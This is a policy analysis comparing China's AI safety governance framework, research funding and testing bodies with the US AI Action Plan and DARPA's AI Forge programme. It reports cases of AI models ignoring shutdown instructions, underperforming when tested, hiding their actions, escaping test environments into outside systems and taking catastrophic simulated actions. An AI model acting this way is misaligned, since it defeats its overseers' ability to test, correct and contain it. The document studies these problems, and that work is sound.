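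Version 3.0 keeps the principle and links it to agents. It calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks" such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控), and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The wording on monitoring and human control repeats Xi's words.

The phrase "preventing loss of control" seems to have moved in the opposite direction, from TC260's framework to Xi's Shanghai speech. TC260 made it a principle in September 2025, about ten months before Xi used it. The timing doesn't prove that his speechwriters took it from the framework, but it supports Sheehan and Singer's view that the document can show where policy is heading.

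Two smaller changes also increase the framework's emphasis on catastrophic risks. The 2024 version promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding sentence in version 3.0 adds risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The general principles now also call for work on shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

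The preface to version 3.0 goes further on loss of control than either earlier edition. It describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves (自我递归提升). It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and manage it. Version 2.0 discussed a "leap" that might happen one day, whereas this preface describes a process that has already begun and whose outcome is uncertain. Because a preface assigns no tasks, the passage is better evidence of the drafters' worries than of what anyone will do. Still, it is striking that a cybersecurity committee published it six months after a five-year plan that treated general AI mainly as something to explore.

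### How version 3.0 sorts the risks

The framework divides risks by where they come from.

| Type of risk | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (内生) | Flaws in models, algorithms, data, or computing facilities and software | False output, insufficient safety alignment, behaviour that departs from expectations, poor interpretability |
| Application (应用) | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use | Agents with too many permissions, robots that injure people, AI-assisted cyberattacks |
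| Derivative (衍生) | AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI escaping human control |

The text of version 1.0 lists only two types of risk, inherent and application. Wen also dates the derivative type to version 2.0, although Geopolitechs attributes all three to version 1.0. TC260's English edition sometimes translates 衍生 ("derivative") as "secondary", the word used in the official English version of Xi's speech.

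The entry closest to alignment research, "unreliable safety mechanisms" (安全机制不可靠), is listed under inherent risks. According to its first sentence, a model fails to "internalise" safety rules when developers do too little safety alignment (安全对齐) in training. Most alignment researchers would accept this technical point. A model can learn to refuse the dangerous requests it saw in training without learning anything that carries over to requests in a new form.

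TC260 then criticises both closed and open models. With closed models, the company alone designs the safety mechanism, outsiders can't easily audit the rules, and users can't adjust them. With open models, anyone can weaken or remove the mechanism, and the developer can't fix every copy once people have downloaded the model. Chinese developers have promoted open models partly because outside security teams can inspect them, so the criticism of closed models suits China's industry much better than the criticism of open ones.

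A separate entry covers behaviour that departs from expectations (行为偏离预期). To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. An accompanying box gives cases from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done. Models have also broken out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

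The box doesn't name any companies, but The Straits Times reports two cases from the preceding months that resemble the box's last item. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the drafters had incidents like these in mind, they could hardly have presented the problem as purely American.

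The entry on taking resources without permission marks the biggest change since 2024, when this behavior was part of a scenario about the distant future. Version 3.0 lists it alongside false output as an ordinary technical fault of current models. The change matters in practice because a standards body can write a test for a fault, but has very little to work with when the risk is that a machine might one day become self-aware.

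The same problem appears elsewhere in the scheme. In the cybersecurity part of application risks, TC260 warns of agents that pursue a legitimate task, independently form an intention to attack, and carry out the attack. Under derivative risks, it mentions AI that escapes human control. An alignment researcher would probably treat all of these as one problem at different levels of severity. Splitting them up could leave model developers, the companies that deploy agents, and the government each responsible for a part, with nobody looking at the whole.

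The entry on interpretability has changed least. In 2024 TC260 wrote that the "black-box or grey-box" workings of AI make outputs hard to predict, errors hard to correct and responsibility hard to trace. Version 3.0 repeats this in slightly different words. In both editions, the main purpose of explanations is to help people repair a system and hold someone accountable after a failure. Neither entry mentions the most important use for alignment, checking whether a model that behaves well in tests does so for the right reasons. This is a missed connection, since the new box describes models that behave differently when they detect a test.

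### Agents

Version 3.0 gives agents the most new attention. Its appendix on managing their risks (智能体风险管理框架) is the longest of the three, at nine of the Chinese edition's 48 pages. Wen attributes this emphasis to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks, which means that what software does online now has effects in the physical world.

The main text lists four kinds of agent risk. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials. In planning, it may misread what the user wants, drift from its plan or have its goal hijacked. The tools it calls may be compromised. Its memory may be wrong, contaminated or stolen. Most of these are ordinary cybersecurity risks in a new kind of software. The planning risks are the closest to alignment because they include mistakes caused by the limits of the agent's own reasoning as well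 as those caused by an attacker.

TC260 had laid the groundwork earlier in the year with a 90-page report on agent safety. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report as covering 11 threats, grouped by whether they relate to how agents perceive, plan, remember or act. The report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also includes measures to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene, which the newsletter interprets as a sign of some concern about losing human control.

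The report proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next year or two. They include standards for testing agents, for agents that work together, and for grading the uses of agents. A general security framework is the most likely to come first.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines requiring developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents. According to the Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. These provisions roughly match what technical AI safety researchers mean by control.

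### What research it asks for

The framework is technically detailed but contains few explicit calls for research. The clearest one in version 1.0's technical measures is for more research and development on testing AI-generated content. This was meant to help counter "cognitive warfare", the use of false or manipulative material against a country's public, and is unrelated to alignment. Under another measure, developers should keep improving explainability until they can clearly explain a system's internal structure and reasoning. Meeting it would take a great deal of research, since nobody could do this for a large model in 2024 and interpretability researchers are still working on it. TC260 made it a duty of developers without suggesting who might do the research.

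Version 2.0 added many practical measures. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 in the safety guidelines alone, including ways to restore an earlier version of a model if a new one goes wrong. The technical measures in Version 2.0 include explainability, kill switches and adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them. Sheehan and Singer highlight the call for an AI safety assessment system, and point out that the science of measuring AI safety is immature in China and everywhere else. The system therefore needs research before it can work well. The only countermeasure they found for open models was a call for someone to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others, which they consider unsatisfying.

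Version 3.0's research needs are easier to find in its descriptions of risk than in any list of tasks. The entry on false output says that there has not yet been a breakthrough in the theory behind machine perception and understanding. The box on unexpected behaviour says that such behaviour puts in doubt whether people can control a model, whether they can interrupt it and whether safety evaluations still work. These concerns are close to the research fields of control, oversight and safety evaluation, and a research council could turn each into a call for proposals.

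The technical countermeasures fill about six pages, and about one of those covers derivative risks, the type that includes escape from human control. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, says the emphasis is on building capacity to test safety, identify content and trace outputs to their source. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told the broadcaster that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. All of this would create demand for testing methods, but none of it comes with a research budget, which a technical document from a standards committee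 couldn't provide.

### What "value alignment" means

The Chinese word for alignment (对齐) appears twice in version 3.0's list of inherent risks, first for the "safety alignment" that helps a model internalise rules and again for "value alignment" (价值观对齐) in an entry about unsuitable training data. TC260 warns that false, biased or similar content in the data affects a model's value alignment. This makes its decisions and outputs less accurate and credible, and may even lead it to produce illegal information (违法信息).

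In a similar entry in Version 1.0, bad data led directly to harmful output, with no mention of values. In the newer wording, bad data damages value alignment, which then leads to harmful output. This is a reasonable claim about how models work, and it fits the earlier finding on alignment pretraining. The dispute is over which values the drafters mean.

A chatbot trained on internet forums might pick up invented medical advice, slurs against a minority and a favourable account of Taiwan's democratisation. TC260's value alignment entry covers all three, the first as inaccuracy, the second as bias and the third as illegal information, if the authorities treat it as such. Researchers in most countries would agree that a model that misleads patients or insults people is failing to do what its makers intended, but they would call a ban on the Taiwan material a content rule. The entry doesn't cover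 a chatbot that was trained on carefully filtered data but hides its abilities from its testers. That belongs under a separate entry on behaviour that departs from expectations, which never mentions values.

In this passage, "value alignment" mostly refers to what a model says, including political content. The argument about what China means by AI safety as a whole is harder to settle.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that political security comes first. Colville's main evidence is a set of standards the CAC issued in March 2025, which require developers to filter training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the standards' list of 31 main risks. In sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write, advocacy of human rights is treated as a possible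 threat to state power. The same set includes the case of Taiwan's democratisation. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments of December 2024 contributed to these standards. Colville concludes that foreign observers were wrong to read those commitments as a sign that China shares their idea of safety.

Colville also tested three approved chatbots by asking in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock statements about the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but added praise for official ones. A few questions to three models are enough to show that political rules shape their answers, but not whether the companies also work on keeping models under control.

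Sheehan and Singer accept much of the same evidence but draw a different conclusion from the framework. They agree that control of politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. They also find that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, both in rhetoric and in practice. But they argue that Beijing is now also sincerely concerned about loss of control and weapons.

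The framework is arguably aimed mainly at readers inside China. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a different AI initiative. The framework has also led to Chinese standards, which would be unnecessary if its purpose were to impress foreigners. However, TC260 does publish an English translation, and it presented version 1.0 as a contribution to global governance.

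Version 3.0, which came out after both articles, strengthens Sheehan and Singer's case. It gives a separate box to models that ignore shutdown instructions, which the drafters had no censorship reason to do. But nothing in the box is compulsory, while the 2,000 questions are. This supports Colville's view and explains much of the disagreement. Colville looked at the rules a company has to satisfy before it can launch a model, where political content dominates, while Sheehan and Singer looked at guidance that shows what officials and their advisers expect to need later.

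The two aims also have more in common than either article describes. Sheehan and Singer remark in passing that AI that escapes human control would also escape the Party's control. But the overlap in training methods has limits. Political training alone does little to reduce the risk of a rogue agent, because a chatbot can recite the official line on Taiwan perfectly and still deceive its testers.

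Chinese AI policy covers both human control and content control, but mostly under different names. A search of policy documents for "value alignment" will find a good deal of content control but may miss the work on human control, which more often appears under "loss of control", "unexpected behaviour" or "agent safety". For now, the rules on content have more force. The May guidelines on agents have begun to narrow this gap, and TC260's planned agent standards could narrow it further if they require companies to test for deception and resistance to shutdown before launch.

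## Who funds and carries out safety research in China

China's national plans refer to AI safety, but the country's grant agencies have put little money into it. In 2026 two large state programmes for AI research invited proposals, one of them with "interpretable" in its title. Only one task across the two programmes was mainly about safety, and it dealt with AI systems that get scientific facts wrong. Chinese researchers still publish more safety papers than they used to, mostly from universities and state-backed laboratories, so they must be getting money from sources that are harder to trace.

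### The Natural Science Foundation's plan for interpretable AI

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, runs "major research plans", each a cluster of projects on one scientific problem. One covers "interpretable and generalizable next-generation AI methods" (可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法). Judging by its title, this plan is the first place a Chinese scientist would look for money to study how models work internally.

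The foundation gives its reasons in the plan's project guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), which lists poor robustness, poor interpretability and heavy dependence on data as basic problems of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. The guide then sets three core questions.

1. Why does deep learning work? The foundation wants mathematical theory on how a network's results depend on the settings chosen before training, how large its errors will be on new data, and whether training settles on a solution.
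2. How can researchers build AI that is interpretable and general? The proposed route is to combine explicit rules with learning, so that systems need less hand-labelled data.
3. How can the new methods help science? This covers physical models, algorithms and open scientific databases.

None of them mentions people's ability to check or correct an AI system. The foundation treats interpretability as a feature to design into new kinds of AI, whereas safety researchers mostly want to look inside the models that companies already sell. The theory of deep learning comes closest to safety researchers' concerns, because if it could predict when a network's good results will carry over to new situations, it would help anyone who has to judge a safety test.

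The research directions for 2026 have less to do with safety than the core questions do. Seven of the 11 directions are for "key support" projects and four are for larger "integrated" projects. Most apply AI to a science or an industry, including deep-space imaging, many-particle quantum physics, fusion reactors, biological components that withstand extreme industrial conditions, disease diagnosis from tissue samples, and aircraft and rocket engines.

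Two of the integrated projects are somewhat relevant to safety. One is a study of what happens inside a network during training, including why networks sometimes lean towards memorising and sometimes towards reasoning. This is interpretability research by most definitions, but the foundation wants to use it to improve training. The team must test its findings on models with at least 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and design a new type of network that outperforms the standard one.

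The other project concerns world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop. The foundation asks for work on uncertainty, planning under risk limits and safe decisions, and it sets numerical targets. The model may break physical constraints such as the conservation of energy in no more than 5% of cases, and robots that use it must succeed in at least 85% of trials on three kinds of task. A robot that can estimate its own uncertainty is safer to be near, but the project doesn't address whether an AI system pursues what its users intend.

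The foundation expects to fund about five key support projects at around 2 million yuan each and about four integrated projects at 3 to 5 million yuan each, all running from 2027 to 2029. That makes 22 to 30 million yuan in direct costs, or roughly $3 million to $4 million. Counted generously, two of the projects have some bearing on safety and would take between a quarter and a third of the money, but none has oversight or alignment as its stated aim. The whole round is worth less than half of the $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues assumed for a single research area in their survey, although research costs less in China.

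Applicants write their own aims and methods within each direction, so a team could still focus the training study on oversight. This would not improve its chances of selection, because the rules give priority to proposals that develop new AI methods or apply them in science.

This call is not a fair basis for judging the 15th Five-Year Plan, because the foundation could not have been responding to the plan's final text, including the line on interpretable algorithms in Box 8. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a summary for the university's researchers, is dated 30 January, six weeks before the legislature approved the plan.

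The same summary lists 17 major research plans, including one on intelligent software that covers work useful for safety, which a search of grant titles for "interpretable" or "safety" would miss. Under this plan, the foundation invites work on formal verification for systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. A key support project in this plan gets about 2.8 million yuan over four years, more than a key support project gets in the interpretability plan. Proofs of this kind don't yet work for large language models, so the link to frontier AI is distant.

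### The Major Program on new-generation AI

The National Science and Technology Major Program on new-generation AI is closer to industrial policy. Its goal, worded similarly to the State Council's 2017 plan, is for Chinese AI to reach the world's leading level and be used more widely in the economy, society and defence. The goal also includes better AI laws and ethical norms, but not safety research.

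The programme's office set out four research directions and six tasks in its first open call of the year, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026). The deadline was 16 July, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program* (2026), so the call came after the five-year plan.

| Direction | Task | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| System for scientific discovery | AI agents for nine areas of science | Up to 18 |
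| Scientific data platform | Data tools and datasets for ten disciplines | 10 |
| Scientific data platform | Data from major research facilities | Up to 10 |
| Computing platform | Storage and data management | 1 |
| Computing platform | Programming tools for Chinese hardware | 1 |
| "Safe and trustworthy" services for science | Finding and repairing scientific hallucinations | 3 |

One of the six tasks is mainly about safety, and it accounts for three of up to 43 projects. The task on AI agents, which has the most projects, requires a success rate of at least 95%, 30,000 users and five scientific breakthroughs. Its description mentions safe operation once but sets no target for it.

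The hallucination task would in effect pay for a large practical trial of step-by-step checking as an oversight method. Three teams will compete on the same problem, which Chinese officials call a horse race (赛马制). Each must build tools that check the key steps in a model's scientific reasoning, trace every important claim to its evidence and produce a record that an auditor can follow. The tools must also deal with tampered software and with errors that grow as several agents pass work between them. They must catch at least 90% of fake citations and cut the average hallucination rate in the main uses by 15% or more without any loss of general ability.

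However, the office is worried about errors, not deception. The problems it lists include invented references, reversed cause and effect, and experiments nobody could carry out. A model that deliberately hid its abilities from testers could pass checks for all of these problems.

The task's title also includes 对齐 ("alignment"), but the task requires the tools to align a model's output with scientific mechanisms (机理对齐). The NSFC guide uses the same word for matching tissue images with medical reports. Neither use concerns human intentions, so searching the two calls for "alignment" would return a false match in each.

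The funding rule may matter more than the choice of topics. Projects must bring at least four yuan from elsewhere for every yuan from the state. A team that builds data tools or scientific agents can seek this money from a company or local government that wants the product, but research on whether a model's good behaviour is genuine has no obvious customer. The matching rule therefore adds public money to work that can already attract other funding. The call does not specify an amount per project, so it is unclear how much the state will contribute to the hallucination task.

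This was only the first batch of 2026, and a later one may treat safety differently. China has many other grant programmes, and the NSFC also funds projects that researchers propose themselves. Any of these could support alignment work under an ordinary computer-science heading. Measuring that support would require collecting grant numbers from hundreds of papers and matching them to budgets.

### Money from outside the grant system

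In the United States and Britain, charities paid for much of the early research on alignment. Chinese researchers have little access to such money. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) checked the claim against national figures on giving. Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. These figures don't separate out AI safety, so Corvino's description is plausible but unconfirmed.

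Foreign donors also face legal obstacles. A foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and the money for any temporary project must go through the partner's bank account. A grant to a university department can meet these conditions, but probably not one to three researchers without an institution. Corvino argues that the rules therefore favour work inside established institutions.

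State investment funds could also support safety research. In March 2025, China's planning agency announced a venture fund for emerging technologies, including AI. In *AI Safety in China #19*, Concordia AI expected the fund to concentrate on development, with some chance of investments in safety. A venture fund needs a return, so it would suit companies that sell testing or monitoring tools better than basic research.

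### An association instead of an institute

The United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries set up AI safety institutes from 2023 onwards. In February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions announced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to those institutes. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), is more modest. It translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety and does not suggest an institute.

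"Network" is the more accurate word. Concordia AI lists eight founding members, all of which existed before:

- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua University, all in Beijing
- three laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two government think tanks: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development

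The association's members include some of the strongest AI research groups in the country, so it doesn't lack expertise. But at the launch, members claimed government backing that no official had publicly confirmed. Concordia AI could not tell what the association's intended role was inside China or whether it could test models. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who presented it in Paris, spoke of combining China's resources and helping international dialogue.

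Its best-known activity since then is the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which it hosted in July 2025 according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. There, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The arrangement gives foreign governments a useful point of contact, but any research still depends on the members and their own budgets.

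### Laboratories, universities and their papers

The most productive member is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution that mainly exists to support China's AI industry and make technical advances. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese bodies that do similar work to foreign safety institutes, notes that safety is not the laboratory's stated focus. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for comparing models that includes tests of truthfulness and resistance to attack. Its influence on safety policy has grown since 2024 because its director now chairs WG9, the standards group on AI safety.

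The best figures on research output come from Concordia AI, which counts Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half-year and identified 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes, the 2026 edition counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, and identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

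Output has therefore almost quadrupled in two years. The real growth could be somewhat lower or higher, since the earlier figure is an average and the later ones are for single months, which can vary with conference deadlines. Classifying papers as "frontier safety" also takes judgment, and the field's boundaries have shifted as models have improved. These problems are too small to explain a fourfold rise. But AI research as a whole has also grown quickly, so the count doesn't show that safety's share of Chinese AI research has increased.

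In 2024 Concordia AI highlighted work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". A year later its newsletter grouped notable papers under misuse, oversight of systems more capable than people, and interpretability. In late 2025 Peking University led a long paper on AI deception, with contributors from Concordia AI. These topics would look familiar to a foreign safety researcher and are much closer to alignment than anything in the two grant calls.

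*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, examines how people could judge work that is too hard for them to assess directly. The researchers propose having people judge a critique of the work, or a critique of that critique, and so on, in the hope that each step is easier than the one before. In experiments, as Concordia AI summarises them, people often found it easier to judge a critique of a critique than the original answer, and they were more often right. AI models struggled to do the same with their own work, which is a serious limit because the method is most attractive if machines can do most of the critiquing. The experiments also had to use questions with known answers so that the judges could be scored, and the results may not hold for superhuman work.

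A team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy tested a related idea in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). Research in this area uses a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The team had two strong models debate each other and let the weak model learn from their arguments. This made the weak model a better supervisor, especially when several weak models worked as a group. The result adds some experimental support for debate, for which most of the evidence is theoretical.

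Other Chinese researchers study how models misbehave. *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), by a team that included researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested 12 language models in 14,400 trials of simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions without being instructed to do harm, then tried to cover them up, and models with stronger reasoning often behaved worse. A simulated war is a poor guide to what a model would do in a real one. But Chinese researchers were ahead of official policy here, since the study came out in March 2025, about a year and a half before TC260 described deception as a fault of current models.

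Some of the evaluation work has dated quickly. PACEbench, a test of hacking ability from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested seven leading models on realistic networks in 2025. AI Safety in China reported that the models managed some simple tasks but did much worse on complex networks, and that none got past real defences. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat, but within a year OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

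### CAICT, the government's tester

CAICT, part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, helps write AI standards, tests models and collects companies' voluntary commitments. Officials are likely to use its views when they decide which risks deserve attention.

In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety with a scheme for ranking risks. It considers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China describes how the main examples came out:

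| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risks already present in current systems | High | High | Not stated | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

The ranking is reasonable for a regulator with limited staff and many present problems, but it works less well as a guide to research. A regulator can write a rule in a few months, but the science needed to control a very capable system may take many years, so the best time to start the research is while the risk still looks unlikely. CAICT partly accepts this, since it also calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

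CAICT's evidence on the more distant risks is uneven. CAICT divides frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness, and supports the self-awareness risk with a case of AI agents talking in a non-human language. But programs don't need to be self-aware to exchange data that people can't read. The first edition of TC260's framework also tied loss of control to self-awareness.

CAICT put much more effort into near-term risks. Along with the report, it released full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. The testers had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. They checked whether the models malfunctioned, for example by producing faulty code, and whether they would help with cyberattacks. They rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

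The most worrying results came from tests in which the models wrote code from a description. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. When testers disguised their requests with more advanced techniques, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted 53.7% of malicious rewriting tasks. CAICT deserves credit for publishing such poor results for three of China's leading developers. However, the tests measure robustness and misuse and provide little evidence about alignment, because a model that writes malware on request is doing what its user wants.

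In the same report, CAICT observed that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. This observation, from a body that runs many of the tests, supports the view that content rules still dominate compulsory testing.

In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of its safety benchmark, less than three months after it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. AI Safety in China reports that the new version adds a category for frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT then invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, though companies that expect a bad result may not register.

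The authorities also started work on a state-led safety benchmark for large models in July. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that concerns about data leaks and hallucinations prompted the work, which suggests that the authorities are returning their focus to everyday reliability.

### What the companies do

Chinese developers have the models and the computing power that university researchers lack. In December 2024, 17 of them signed safety commitments, promising to pay for dedicated safety teams and to advance research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised these teams and what data they used for testing.

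The teams appear to be small. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. At nine companies, that would make 45 to 90 people. The two run a safety training community whose students often work at these companies, so they have some basis for the estimate, but they were also asking for donations to address the shortage. They say the teams stay small because project leaders want their senior researchers to work on making models more capable and are unwilling to delay development.

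There are signs of more activity in late 2026. Concordia AI's 15 October briefing covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. Developers have a commercial reason to work on reward hacking, since cheating on tasks makes an agent less useful to customers.

Companies publish very little about their safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results available by launch day, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The share with published results would probably be higher among the most capable models, because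 many of the 857 must be minor versions. Missing results also don't prove that a company did no testing, since many of these models must have gone through tests to meet the regulator's launch standards, with results that only the company and the regulator saw.

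## The United States: the AI Action Plan and the AI Forge programme

The US government called for research on value alignment in 2016, before China had a national AI strategy. That October, the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council published a National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. One of its seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, which included "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Because future systems might rewrite their own software, the plan asked for research on four problems that researchers still work on: how a system could check its behaviour against its designers' goals, how people could confine it during evaluation, how it could learn its users' values, and how it could keep those values after rewriting itself.

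The first Trump administration kept the safety strategy when it updated the plan in 2019. The Biden administration also kept it in its 2023 update, which mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence. But the plans only coordinated the work of federal agencies and had no budgets. The clearest investment came in 2023, when NSF opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by the charity Open Philanthropy. NSF awarded the first $10.9 million that autumn. By then DARPA had also run programmes on explainable AI and on making AI resistant to attack.

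### The Action Plan's case for safety research

The second Trump administration talks much less about AI safety, but its main AI strategy still includes support for safety research. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 with the goal of winning a global AI race, has a section on investing in "interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs". It argues that engineers understand in general how large language models work but often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. This makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, and therefore makes the system hard to use in defence or other areas where lives are at stake.

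Safety researchers would accept this reasoning, but many would conclude that developers should slow down until they understand their systems better. The Action Plan concludes instead that breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully in national security, and it places the section under accelerating innovation. This framing gives a government focused on competition a reason to pay for interpretability research, but it also ties the research to the armed forces' intended uses.

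The section recommends the DARPA-led programme that became AI Forge, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, as partners. It also recommends that the next federal AI research plan prioritise these subjects, and that agencies organise a hackathon where academics test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. These are White House recommendations without the force of law, and the section sets no budget or deadline. But it names an agency to lead the work, which the safety passages in China's five-year plan don't do, and DARPA has its own funding.

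It is unclear whether the government has published the new research plan. The administration asked for public comments on it in spring 2025, and the Action Plan called it "forthcoming". DARPA's research agenda, published in June 2026, drew on the Action Plan, conversations with the people who wrote it and a workshop, but did not cite a new research plan. Either the plan had not appeared by then or it had no visible effect on the programme closest to its subject.

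### From one recommendation to AI Forge

In January 2026, the organisers of AI Forge held a workshop where eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of problems that matter for national security. DARPA turned the list into a report with 15 research challenges, which it published on 1 June and plans to update every six months. The report does not name the eight companies.

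The accompanying request for information, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave universities three weeks to reply. It proposed university-led projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, with several awards annually. Each university could send only one response, and DARPA received nearly 130.

The terms became more specific over the summer. Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the forum through which universities apply, and a governing council of officials and others chooses the projects. According to GovSignals, each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million including overheads, half the upper figure in DARPA's request. Teams get cloud access to frontier models and computing power, and these costs don't count towards the main budget. This partly answers the objection that only the companies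 can do such research.

Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so companies in the forum, their competitors and researchers abroad could all use a new interpretability tool. This approach comes close to treating safety research as a public good, which is unusual for a programme with a military purpose.

It is still unclear who, if anyone, has won funding. The forum's site showed no active projects on 26 August 2026, but applications had closed only two days earlier, according to the grant-search site Granted AI. In late October, DARPA's programme page gave the number of responses from universities but listed no awards, though DARPA may have made some since then. Each project has 12 months, so results are unlikely before late 2027, more than two years after the Action Plan.

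The programme also looks small for its agenda. It plans "several" awards a year, each for a single challenge, so many of the 15 challenges would have no team in the first year. The first interpretability challenge is close to the work on models' internal reasoning that O'Brien and colleagues' specialists thought too hard for $10 million. A first-round team would have at most $1.5 million and one year. Free computing power helps, and new rounds about every six months could let a good team continue, but the format suits testing tools and prototypes better than slow basic research.

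### What the challenges ask

DARPA divides the challenges equally among its three research areas.

| Area | What the five challenges cover |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of behaviour inside a model; failures that develop over long tasks; automated explanations; decisions by agents; evaluation of AI-generated science |
| Control | Models that know their limits; records of a system's components; containment of agents; correction during use; tests that predict real performance |
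| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data; attackers that adapt; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks |

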